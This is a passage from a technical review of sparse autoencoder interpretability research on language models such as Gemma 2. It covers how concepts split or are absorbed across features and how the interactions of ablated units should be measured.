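The researchers began pooling components later, when they added translation and verbs, which required a union. *Accepted Papers* from CogInterp, a 2025 workshop on cognition in deep learning models, lists an earlier version by the same eight researchers, a poster called *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. The 2026 version replaces "Composable" with "Causal" in the title. The poster's abstract covers only countries and their facts, for which single components were enough.

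The new tasks also narrowed one finding. The workshop abstract reports that, within relation components, features in later layers tend to have a stronger effect on the output. In the 2026 study, this still holds for the country facts, the past tense and the first letter, but for capitalisation and the three translation languages, features in later layers tend to have a weaker effect.

Deng and colleagues repeated the country task with Gemma 2 9B, and the components were again similar from prompt to prompt. Steering to another country succeeded in 93% of cases, steering to another fact in 97%, and steering to both at once in 92%. The figures for the smaller model were 96%, 93% and 90%. Some combinations of country and fact succeeded far less often than the average. Steering Gemma 2 9B to Russia's currency worked on only 2 of 18 prompts, and steering it to China's language worked on 9 of 18.

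The replication is good evidence that the procedure also works on a larger model in the same family. The researchers did not repeat the translation or verb tasks with Gemma 2 9B, so the replication provides no evidence about unions.

### A trial with transcoders

The researchers also tried the procedure on transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Its features therefore describe what the MLP computes rather than what the residual stream contains.

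They looked for components for the three translation languages, and had to change the method in several ways. They lowered the correlation threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 and skipped the deletion of high-density features. This produced very large components that overlapped a good deal. To separate the languages, they kept only the features that belonged to one language and to neither of the others. If $N(r)$ is the set of features found for language $r$, the set they used was

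$$L(r) = N(r) \setminus \bigcup_{r' \neq r} N(r') .$$

This keeps what is specific to French and discards whatever French shares with Spanish and German, including any features for translation in general. An intersection across languages would instead keep only what the languages share.

Steering from one language to another then succeeded about 27% of the time, compared with 98% for the SAE components. The model's answers were also hard to change by ablation. The researchers found components with a clear effect for only seven of the eleven words, and on some prompts, ablating essentially all the most active features didn't change the answer. They attribute this at least partly to information in the transcoders' error term, the part of the MLP output that the transcoder fails to predict. Another likely reason is that transcoders cover only the MLPs, so ablating their features doesn't remove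 what the attention heads pass directly to later layers through the residual stream.

The components included language features that Hanna and colleagues had selected by hand in a demonstration of circuit-tracing software. Two different methods found the same features, which is some support for the procedure. But so many things changed at once that it is hard to tell what caused the low success rate. The very large components also suggest that the thresholds strongly influence how many components a concept appears to have.

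### Nested components for animals

Three further tasks were excluded because Gemma 2 2B could not accurately conjugate Spanish verbs, give facts about Nobel Prize winners, or classify animals. The animal task covered the taxonomic class, order and family of 26 animals. Steering worked poorly on this task, but its components had an interesting structure.

As the prompt became more specific, moving from class to order to family, the component for a given animal generally kept its features and gained new ones. The study illustrates this with the angelfish.

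The components also reflected how the animals are related. Deng and colleagues compared the family components of every two animals by their Jaccard distance, which for sets $A$ and $B$ is

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

If one component has 10 features, another has 8 and they share 6, the two contain 12 different features and the distance between them is 1 − 6/12 = 0.5. Identical sets have a distance of 0, and sets with nothing in common have a distance of 1. The researchers then applied agglomerative clustering, which starts with each animal in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. The resulting tree was very accurate for classes, such as mammals and birds, but contained notable mistakes for orders and families. The model also made mistakes on these questions, so it is unclear whether the tree's errors come from the procedure or the model.

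If the three sets for the angelfish fit inside one another, their intersection across prompts is the class component and their union is the family component. The intersection would therefore drop the features that the model adds for the more specific questions. The China components did not have this problem, because a country's capital and its currency are equally specific. For a concept that appears in both general and detailed questions, an intersection may keep only the features used for the most general question.

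## Why one feature can miss part of a concept

In the Gemma 2 study, the word "love" needed two components. One possible reason is that SAEs are trained for accuracy and sparsity, and neither requires each concept to have its own feature. An SAE can therefore divide a concept among several features even if the model represents it along a single direction.

### Splitting

Splitting replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. Researchers usually notice it when they compare SAEs of different sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger SAE had three, with one firing on the letters in such text, one on the digits and one on the encoded ASCII characters.

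Narrower features can make an SAE sparser. Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. An SAE with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both reconstruct the inputs perfectly, but the larger SAE has no single feature for blue. It represents blue as the union of its features for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, so ablating one of them leaves the other two intact.

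Some splits are easy to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B and found one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". They detected the split by training a simple classifier to recognise the letter from the $k$ most useful features. Its F1 score jumped when $k$ rose from 1 to 2, because the second feature covered tokens that the first one missed. A union of the two features covers both cases, so this kind of split does little harm to a researcher who uses unions.

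### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still seems to work. It fires on most examples of its concept but fails to fire on some, where a more specific feature also carries the general information.

The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose the model represents two properties of a token, starting with S and being the word "short", along perpendicular directions $s$ and $q$ of length 1. The word "short" always starts with S, so its vector is $s + q$, while the vector for "sand" is $s$.

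| Token | Vector | Activations with one feature per property | Activations with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| sand | $s$ | S feature: 1 | S feature: 1 |
| short | $s + q$ | S feature: 1, "short" feature: 1 | "short" feature: $\sqrt{2}$ |

With absorption, the "short" feature has the direction $(s+q)/\sqrt{2}$, so an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ reproduces the vector exactly. Neither SAE makes any error, but on "short" the absorbing SAE has one active feature instead of two, and its activations add up to 1.41 instead of 2. Training therefore favours it whether the penalty is on the number of active features or on the sum of their activations.

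Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial vectors, which they generated from four properties with known, perpendicular directions. They trained an SAE with four features on these vectors. When the properties occurred independently, each feature matched one property. The researchers then changed the data so that one property, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only with another, present in 25%. The feature for the common property stopped firing whenever the rarer property was present, and the rarer property's feature combined both directions. The other two features still matched their properties perfectly.

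Researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B in 2024. In one sparse autoencoder for layer 3, feature 6510 identified tokens that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", a word the model can spell. Feature 1085 activated instead, on "short" and on variants such as "SHORT". The researchers then had the model name the first letter of "short", ablated features one at a time, and measured how far the model's score for S exceeded its average score for the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 changed this difference much more than ablating any other feature.

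That effect could have come from another property of the word, so the researchers also trained a linear probe, a classifier whose weights define a direction for "starts with S". Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S feature's similarity. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the stream. When they projected the probe's direction out of feature 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared.

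Absorption creates a conflict between a union's coverage and its specificity. A union that covers "starts with S" has to include feature 1085, but zeroing that feature also removes whatever else it represents about the word "short". Something similar could be happening in the Gemma 2 study's verb task, where the model has to give first letters, though nobody has tested this. The information that "sink" starts with S may be partly in the features for "sink" itself, which would help explain why steering worked best with a separate set for each verb and transformation.

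Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not get rid of it. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the same first-letter task to measure its extent. In one SAE with about 65,000 features, 40 of them active on a typical token, each letter had about 79 absorbing features. Of these, 26 accounted for half of the absorbed tokens, and the rest of the tokens were spread across the others. A union for a letter would therefore need dozens of features, most of which would add very little.

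Even that union would miss some tokens. Across all 36 SAEs, absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that a letter's main feature missed, though the share reached 50 to 71% in some Top-K SAEs. Some sparse ReLU SAEs had no feature for the letter. In other cases, the model itself seems to represent the letter weakly. For example, the main feature for "m" missed 243 Indonesian verb tokens that a probe classified correctly, and absorption accounted for only 6 of them.

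Zhang and colleagues also dispute the usual description of absorption as a specific concept absorbing a general one that contains it. None of the 7,067 absorbing features they found was nested inside the main feature for its letter, but this is weak evidence because an absorbing feature by definition fires where the main one is silent. Stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens on which these features fire don't start with the letter. In one SAE, the main S feature missed 682 tokens, and a feature for the letter sequence "st" absorbed 306 of them. That feature also fires on *isStatic* and *RestController*. The concepts "starts with S" and "contains st" overlap, but neither includes the other, and the SAE uses the more specific feature where they overlap.

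### Sharding and hedging

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (October 2026) describe "sharding", in which features have nearly the same decoder direction but very different encoder weights, and so fire in different contexts. An SAE might have one feature for colour words before a noun and another for colour words after a verb, both of which add the same colour direction. These two features differ only in when they fire, unlike the features for blue squares and blue circles.

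A worked example comes from an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. One feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". On a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations at positions where neither feature was active raised the score of the same preselected next token, "aim", by an average of 0.56 for the first and 0.61 for the second. The changes caused by the two additions had a cosine similarity of 0.94, so the rest of the model responded to both directions in almost the same way. The directions themselves are less alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (an angle of about 42 degrees).

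Sharding is hard to distinguish from absorption by firing patterns alone. Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, which they associate with sharding. In 15.3%, one feature fired mostly at positions where the other also fired, which they consider compatible with absorption. But absorption can also produce separate firing, as in the "short" example above, where the S feature and the absorbing feature never fire together. The cosine between their directions is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, just above Zhang and Wang's main threshold of 0.7 for counting two features as redundant. Some of the 21.5% may therefore be cases of absorption.

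When a concept is split into shards that fire in different contexts, a single prompt reveals only the shards that fire in its context. A union built from that prompt misses the others, and ablating it leaves them able to fire elsewhere. Keeping only the features that fire in every prompt can miss even more. If one "love" feature fires only in Spanish prompts and another only in French ones, the intersection contains neither, although both add the same direction.

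Redundancy is also most common among the features that contribute most to the total activation. Zhang and Wang ranked the features in over 600 SAEs by their average share of that total. In the median SAE, the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the average active feature. The Gemma 2 study starts from the five most active features on each token, so its components may include more near-duplicates than a random selection of features would.

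Hedging is a different kind of distortion, in which a feature for one concept also carries a little of another. It arises when an SAE has too few features and some properties tend to occur together. Suppose property B is present on 20% of the tokens that have property A, and never without it. The SAE has only one feature for both, which fires with strength 1 whenever A is present. If the two directions are perpendicular and the feature's direction is A plus $c$ times B, the average squared error on these tokens is

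$$0.8\,c^2 + 0.2\,(1-c)^2 .$$

The error is 0.2 at $c = 0$, a pure A feature, and falls to its minimum of 0.16 at $c = 0.2$. The SAE therefore minimizes its error by adding some B to every token with A, even though B is usually absent. The sparsity penalty doesn't cause this, since the same single feature is active either way. However, a stricter limit on active features can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs with too few active features per token learned mixtures of correlated properties. In the example, ablating the A feature also changes the amount of B in the stream, even though the feature doesn't represent B.

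### Repetition across layers and the case of grammatical number

Features for one concept can also recur from layer to layer. The residual stream carries information forward, so SAEs trained on 26 layers can represent the same information up to 26 times. This repetition may partly explain the chains of features in the Gemma 2 study's components. Suppose layer 5 adds information about China to a token and no later layer adds it again. Removing that information after layer 5 should then stop the China features in every later layer from firing. If some still fire, the information must also come from another source, and a union would need features from more than one layer.

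Solinsky and Pakhomov's November 2026 study, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, avoids much of this repetition by training SAEs on what each attention or MLP block adds to the stream, rather than on the running total. They examined how Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They concluded that certain features were still shared between layers. The features in the last layers that promote a singular or plural verb had directions that belonged to the model's output matrix, which converts the final vector into a score for each token.

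To measure a feature's effect, they used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They replaced the feature's value in one opening with its value in the other, and measured how much the model's preference for singular verbs changed. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the preference changed as much as it would have if they had changed the noun itself.

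In Pythia-70M's embedding, the table that gives each token its initial vector, eight features for plural nouns passed the threshold of 0.2 on one set of sentences. On a scale where changing the whole noun counts as 1, removing the strongest of these features from plural nouns scored 0.64 and removing the weakest scored 0.20. Several specialised by meaning. One fired most strongly on words for people, such as "men" and "children", another on objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words to do with art, religion and learning. The plural concept seems to be split by the meaning of the noun, but the features' effects overlap a great deal, since the eight scores add up to 3.6.

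The researchers also found "bundles" of features that behaved almost identically. Two plural-noun features in the first MLP block had nearly the same effects on all later features, and two plural-verb features in the last attention block consistently fired together. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs had split single features for no good reason. Zhang and Wang point out that an SAE can merge two features that always fire together with the same strength and lose nothing in the reconstruction, so sparsity doesn't explain such bundles. The bundles may therefore result from imperfect training, or their features may differ in ways that don't affect the verb.

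Larger models had fewer number features. On the same set of sentences, Gemma 2 2B had three and Llama 3.1 8B had two, and one feature was dominant in each model. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that this happened even though they used larger SAEs for these models. But Gemma's SAE was smaller relative to the size of the model, with about 7 features per embedding dimension compared with 16 for Pythia-70M. This could also account for some of the difference.

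### Whether features recur in another training run

If a feature belongs to the model, an SAE trained on the same data from a different random start should find it again. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on language models, which found that such SAEs learn different features. How much they differ depends on what counts as the same feature.

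Two features can agree in their direction, in when they fire, or in what happens to the output when a researcher ablates them. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two can disagree completely, even in SAEs with perfect reconstruction. Two features may have the same direction and never fire together, or always fire together and have perpendicular directions. If the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map, the similarity of their ablation effects is the product

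$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho \cdot \cos\theta ,$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their activations over many inputs and $\theta$ is the angle between their directions after the map. Shards that never fire together have $\rho = 0$, so ablating them changes the output on entirely different tokens. This is compatible with the determiner example, where adding the two directions at the same position had almost the same effect.

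Splitting also makes features look less stable than they are. If one SAE has a feature that another SAE splits into $n$ equal parts, each part's activations have a similarity of $\sqrt{1/n}$ with the original, which is 0.5 for four parts. Matching features one to one would then give a low score, even though the four parts together reproduce the original perfectly.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, directly compared the effects of ablating features in vision encoders, which turn images into vectors. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and paired 128 features from each SAE with their closest counterparts in the other four. Li then ablated the two features in each pair separately and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.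 Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pairs passed when Li shuffled them or used SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random.

A cheaper calculation predicted most of these results without running the later layers. It uses the error

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is again the similarity of their activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li predicts a pass if the error is at most 0.25. Two equally strong features with $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.9$ have an error of 0.29 and just fail, although each similarity looks high by itself. This rule was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting.

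A good share of features recur in what they do, at least in image models, but many don't. Li also cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which subspaces, meaning all the combinations of a group of directions, recurred across training runs even where single features did not. This is encouraging for unions, because two SAEs may split "love" into different features that together cover the same space.

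### Spread out in the model, or only in the SAE

Leask and colleagues make the most general argument that the SAE is the cause. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into simpler ones. Two experiments suggest that SAEs don't find such a set. If SAEs did, a researcher could count how many features the model uses for "love".

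In the first, the researchers transferred features from larger SAEs to smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They found many features that improved the reconstruction, which meant the smaller SAE had lacked that information, and many that made it worse because they overlapped with existing features. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. A union can therefore rejoin the pieces of a concept that an SAE has split up, but it can't recover information the SAE never learned.

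The second experiment used a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on the model's activations. It rebuilt 49,152 directions from 2,304 simpler ones, using about four for each. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When GPT-4o mini was given the descriptions of the simpler directions and asked to choose the matching feature from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

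These results show that the number of features for a concept depends on the size of the SAE, but not which number is right for the model. The meta-SAE is itself a sparse autoencoder whose size the researchers chose, and it explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

The number of features an SAE gives to a direction also depends on its training objective. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary SAE gave 593 features to a single high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output as well as its activations gave it two. Changing that direction after the first token had no effect on the model's behavior, so the 593 features don't show that the model represents something in 593 parts.

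Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, changed the objective on purpose, by training an SAE for GPT-2 large together with a meta-SAE. The main SAE pays a penalty for every feature whose direction $d_i$ the meta-SAE can easily rebuild as $\hat{d}_i$:

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The penalty is 1 for a perfect rebuild and approaches 0 as the error grows, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. An ordinary SAE had one feature for both senses of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too", while the penalised SAE had a feature for each. It also split three uses of "let" among three features. Joint training with the penalty set to zero had no systematic effect, so the penalty was responsible for the overall change. However, the penalty also raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%, and inserting the SAE worsened the model's predictions by 3.1% instead of 2.5%.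 Verbal descriptions fitted the features only slightly better, with the score rising from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1.

In GPT-2 large, one SAE had a single feature for "too" and another had two. This supports the view that the number of features depends on the SAE, since the model was the same. It also shows that fewer features are not always more accurate, because the single feature merged two senses of "too" that are different concepts.

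Some concepts also seem to be spread out in the model itself. Shi and colleagues mention a model that tracks the number of characters in a line of text along a curve. A curve does not fit along a single direction, so the concept takes up several dimensions of the model and an SAE has to cover it with several features, although the number of features still depends on the SAE. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that promotes plural verbs only when other words stand between the subject and the verb. That division follows the path the information takes through the model, so it is less likely to be an accident of training the SAE.

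To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on one SAE's list of features. The "short" experiment comes closest to providing it. The probe found a single direction for "starts with S" without using an SAE, and probes of this kind identified first letters better than the best single features of any Gemma Scope SAE tested. Removing that direction from feature 1085 removed the feature's effect on spelling. This suggests that the model has one direction for S, which the SAE has divided among many features, although the researchers tested the causal effect in detail on only one word. If several features kept separate effects after the probe's direction was removed from them, the concept would more likely be spread out in the model itself.

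Researchers can also check whether later layers treat the features differently. They hardly did in the determiner example, which suggests that the split came from the SAE rather than the model. Solinsky and Pakhomov would like a general method for determining from an MLP's weights whether it can distinguish two features with similar directions. Without such a method, researchers can repeat the analysis with SAEs of other sizes and from other training runs, then compare the effects of ablating each whole union instead of comparing the unions' members.

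The Gemma 2 study did none of this for "love", so its SAEs may have split a single part of the model's representation. Zhang and colleagues list an absorbing feature in their SAEs for the same model that fires on *love*, *Liebe*, *aime* and *amor*, which hints that this happened. If ablating that one feature made Gemma 2 2B stop producing the word in all three translation prompts, the need for a union would probably come from the original study's SAEs. If the model still produced *amor*, either it would have another source for the concept or the feature would be another incomplete piece of it.

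## How several causes of one output combine

If Gemma 2 still produces *amor* after a researcher ablates a "love" feature, either the feature doesn't contribute to the answer or something else has made up for its loss. Ablating the feature and other components separately and then together helps tell these cases apart.

### Additive, redundant and mutually dependent causes

Let $E(A)$ be the effect of ablating unit A, meaning the amount by which some measure of the output falls. Let $E(A,B)$ be the effect of ablating A and B in the same forward pass. The interaction of the two units is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

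$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B).$$

Three tiny networks illustrate what its values mean. Units A and B are both active in each network before the ablation. The first network adds 2 to its output for each active unit. The second is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one unit is active. The third is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both are active.

| Network | $E(A)$ | $E(B)$ | $E(A,B)$ | $I(A,B)$ |
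|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| OR gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

An interaction of zero means the causes are additive. A positive interaction is typical of redundant causes, where each unit can make up for the loss of the other. A negative one is typical of mutually dependent causes, where losing either unit does all the damage. The term "synergy" can mislead, because researchers often use it when a joint ablation does more than the separate ones combined. An OR gate behaves this way, and either of its units can produce the output alone.

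A chain of features can produce the same negative interaction as an AND gate. Suppose a feature in layer 5 affects the output only by activating a feature in layer 6. Ablating either feature, or both, removes the same contribution, as it would with an AND gate. The components in the Gemma 2 study connect features in neighbouring layers, so some may contain such chains.

Testing pairs isn't always enough, either. In an OR gate with three inputs, ablating any one or two of them changes nothing. Every pair has an interaction of zero, as if the inputs did nothing, and only ablating all three reveals that they matter.

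### Causes that single ablations miss

Philosophers call the situation in the OR gate overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains it with a classic example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it. According to the counterfactual theory of causation, an event is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. By this test neither throw is a cause, because the other rock would still have broken the bottle. Ablating one unit at a time applies the same test to a neural network, so it can miss every unit in a redundant set.

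Several causes of one output can mask each other through saturation. In an example of Mueller's, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third neuron that predicts country names. If either detector alone brings the third neuron close to its maximum, ablating the other has almost no effect, so each looks unnecessary on prompts that contain both kinds of term. Prompts with only one kind would show that both detectors matter, so Mueller recommends testing on varied prompts.

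In preemption, one cause prevents another from having its effect. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, Billy's passes through empty air, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. One example in language models is backup heads, attention heads that begin to contribute once a researcher ablates the heads that normally do the job. Suppose head A adds 2 to the output and keeps head B from adding anything, but B adds 1.5 when A is gone. Then $E(A)$ is 0.5, $E(B)$ is 0 and $E(A,B)$ is 2, which gives an interaction of 1.5. Single ablations detect A but underestimate its contribution, and they miss B. If B fully compensated for the loss of A, they would miss both heads.

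A researcher who has found A can keep it ablated and search again, and ablating B will then have an effect. Under overdetermination, ablating A or B alone has no effect, so the researcher can't find the first one this way. Testing every combination takes too long, so Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds the most effective unit at each step, as a compromise. But if no single unit has an effect, there is no basis for choosing the first one.

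Another remedy is to activate units as well as ablate them. If both inputs of an OR gate are inactive on a prompt, activating either one produces the output, whereas activating just one inactive input of an AND gate does not when the other is also inactive. Activating units one at a time therefore reveals redundant causes, which single ablations miss, but ablation is still needed to find causes that only work together.

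It is unclear how often overdetermination occurs in practice. When Mueller wrote, researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not confirmed a case of simultaneous overdetermination. Mueller expects that contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. If redundant components exist, the Gemma 2 study's method would tend to rank them low, because it scores components by the effect of ablating each one separately. A researcher could then leave them out of the union even though any one of them could supply the concept.

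### Additive heads in factual recall

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found additive contributions when they studied how Pythia-2.8b recalls facts. They used 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as *Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of*. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Every head adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits are almost a linear function of that stream, so the researchers could calculate how much each head directly adds to each token's logit. They also split each head's contribution into the part that comes from the subject (the Colosseum) and the part that comes from the relation ("is in the country of").

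Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their contribution to the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They promote facts about the subject regardless of the question. On a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, for example, a subject head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote many countries whenever the question is about a country, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last token also promote a wide range of possible answers.

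Italy is a country and is associated with the Colosseum, so every source supports it. The model ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. The two wrong answers fit this account because each has only one of those properties.

Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several parts each raise the right answer's logit, the parts promote different sets of tokens, and their sum favours the right answer even if some parts alone would not. They found the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model.

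The direct contributions add up because the architecture adds them, so the informative finding is that the parts differ and that each supports the right answer. The calculation leaves out a head's effects through later layers, so ablating two heads could still produce an interaction, for example if a backup head took over.

A toy example from the same paper shows that additive contributions can also produce interactions if the researcher measures something other than logits. A model decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit of "yes" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the logit of "no" is always 1.5. For the number 12, "yes" wins by 2 to 1.5, but removing either circuit makes it lose by 1 to 1.5. The interaction is 0 when measured on the logit. If the measure is instead 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, removing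 either circuit alone has an effect of 1, and so does removing both, so the interaction is −1, as in an AND gate. If the logit of "no" were only 0.5, either circuit alone would be enough for 12, and the same additive contributions would look like an OR gate.

### French features and the scale of measurement

The choice of measure matters for a claim about French features in the study of language-specific features by Deng and colleagues, who used directional ablation. They ran the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To find a language's features, they subtracted each feature's average activation over the other nine languages from its average in that language. In most languages one feature stood out, but some had a strong second one.

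The researchers then ablated the top two French features, separately and together, and measured the rise in cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. In some layers, ablating both features raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the separate rises. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint rise was about equal to the sum. The researchers concluded that the features of any language have a "synergistic relationship".

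Purely additive units can produce the same pattern. Suppose two units each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, and the only other possible token has a logit of 0. If the right answer leads by $m$, the loss is

$$L(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m}).$$

With both units the lead is 4 and the loss 0.018. With one unit the lead is 2 and the loss 0.127, and with neither the lead is 0 and the loss 0.693. The table gives the effects on this and three other measures:

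| Measure | Removing one unit | Removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the lead (logits) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Rise in loss | 0.109 | 0.675 | 0.457 |
| KL divergence | 0.073 | 0.603 | 0.457 |
| Fall in the right answer's probability | 0.101 | 0.482 | 0.280 |

Removing both units raises the loss by more than three times the sum of the increases from removing each one alone, even though neither unit affects the other's contribution. The loss hardly changes while the right answer has a large lead, and changes faster as the lead shrinks. Removing one unit reduces the lead, so removing the second then raises the loss more than removing it alone would.

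The apparent interaction can change sign. If the other token has a logit of 4 instead of 0, the two tokens start with equal logits. Removing one unit then lowers the right answer's probability by 0.381, and removing both lowers it by 0.482. The interaction is −0.280, so the same two units now look mutually dependent.

The French-feature study doesn't rule out this explanation, because it reports the effects only as changes in loss. Its results for Spanish and Japanese don't either. Ablating French features hardly affected the loss on Japanese text, and small additive contributions produce almost no apparent synergy. If each unit in the example contributed only 0.1 to a lead of 4, the joint rise in loss would exceed the sum of the separate rises by 5%. On Spanish text the effects were larger in some layers, and in several layers the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish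 features. But apparent synergy requires both features to have an effect, so if only the shared feature matters for Spanish, the joint rise will equal the sum.

The French features may still be redundant. Researchers could test this by repeating the ablations and measuring how far the right token's logit falls relative to the logits of particular rival tokens. A positive interaction on that scale would be much better evidence that one feature makes up for the loss of the other. The same caution applies to the Gemma 2 study's KL divergences, because a union can have a larger effect than the sum of its components' effects without any redundancy.

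In a follow-up, *LangFIR* (2026), Wong, Sajjad and Siddique used a different method to find language features. They collected features that fired on all of 100 sentences in one language, then discarded those that also fired on all of 100 sequences of random tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually left fewer than five features per language. Ablating a language's top two features together raised the loss almost only in that language, although ablating the English features had hardly any effect. This supports the finding that such features are specific to a language, but ablating two features together cannot show how they combine.

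Wong and colleagues also made models translate into a chosen language by adding the features' directions to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding one feature produced most of the improvement, and adding more helped only modestly. The extra features may be weaker, or they may supply the same information as the top feature. Adding the second feature without the first would help distinguish these possibilities.

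### Neurons that seem to hold the same fact

Research on "degenerate knowledge neurons" centers on the claim that models store facts redundantly. Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neuron" in 2022 for a neuron that gets a large share of the credit when a model completes a fact. To assign credit, researchers raise the neuron's activation in small steps from a baseline to its actual value and add up how much each step changes the probability of the right answer.

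Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* that different knowledge neurons can store the same fact. They describe a fact with ten knowledge neurons, in which suppressing either neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3, 4 and 5 has little effect, but suppressing all five makes the answer much less likely. They call such neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job but also have jobs of their own. They reported degenerate neurons in two multilingual models. They also reported them in BERT and GPT-2, which they took as evidence that the multilingual models were not just storing the fact once for each language.

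Because testing every subset would take too long, they searched only for pairs. They kept neurons whose separate suppression lowered the answer's probability by at most $T_{\text{low}}$, then kept pairs whose joint suppression lowered it by more than $T_{\text{high}}$. Every pair that passes must satisfy

$$I > T_{\text{high}} - 2\,T_{\text{low}} .$$

If $T_{\text{high}}$ is more than twice $T_{\text{low}}$, the search can return only pairs with a positive interaction, so redundant behavior on the prompts used to find the pairs is no evidence for redundancy. The evidence would be better if the pairs also behaved redundantly on other wordings of the fact, or if many more pairs met the search criteria than among randomly chosen neurons.

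Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, replaced the pairs with groups of any size. They clustered strongly connected knowledge neurons and kept the groups that could produce the answer on their own. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.32% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. In the same comparison, suppressing one neuron of a pair found by the earlier search raised the probability by 0.8%, and suppressing both lowered it by only 0.9%.

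For facts with exactly two groups, suppressing one group lowered the probability by 7.9% on average and suppressing both lowered it by 53%. Whether this shows redundancy depends on how confident the model was to begin with. If the model gives the answer a probability of 99% and each group adds 2.3 to its logit, suppressing one group lowers the probability by about 8% and suppressing both lowers it by about 50%, even though the groups' effects on the logit simply add. But if the model starts at 1% and suppressing one of two equal groups lowers that by 7.9%, additive groups would produce a joint fall of only about 15%, so a fall of 53% would be strong evidence of redundancy. Percentages averaged over many facts cannot distinguish these cases. The groups were also selected because they work on their own, which favours redundancy from the start.

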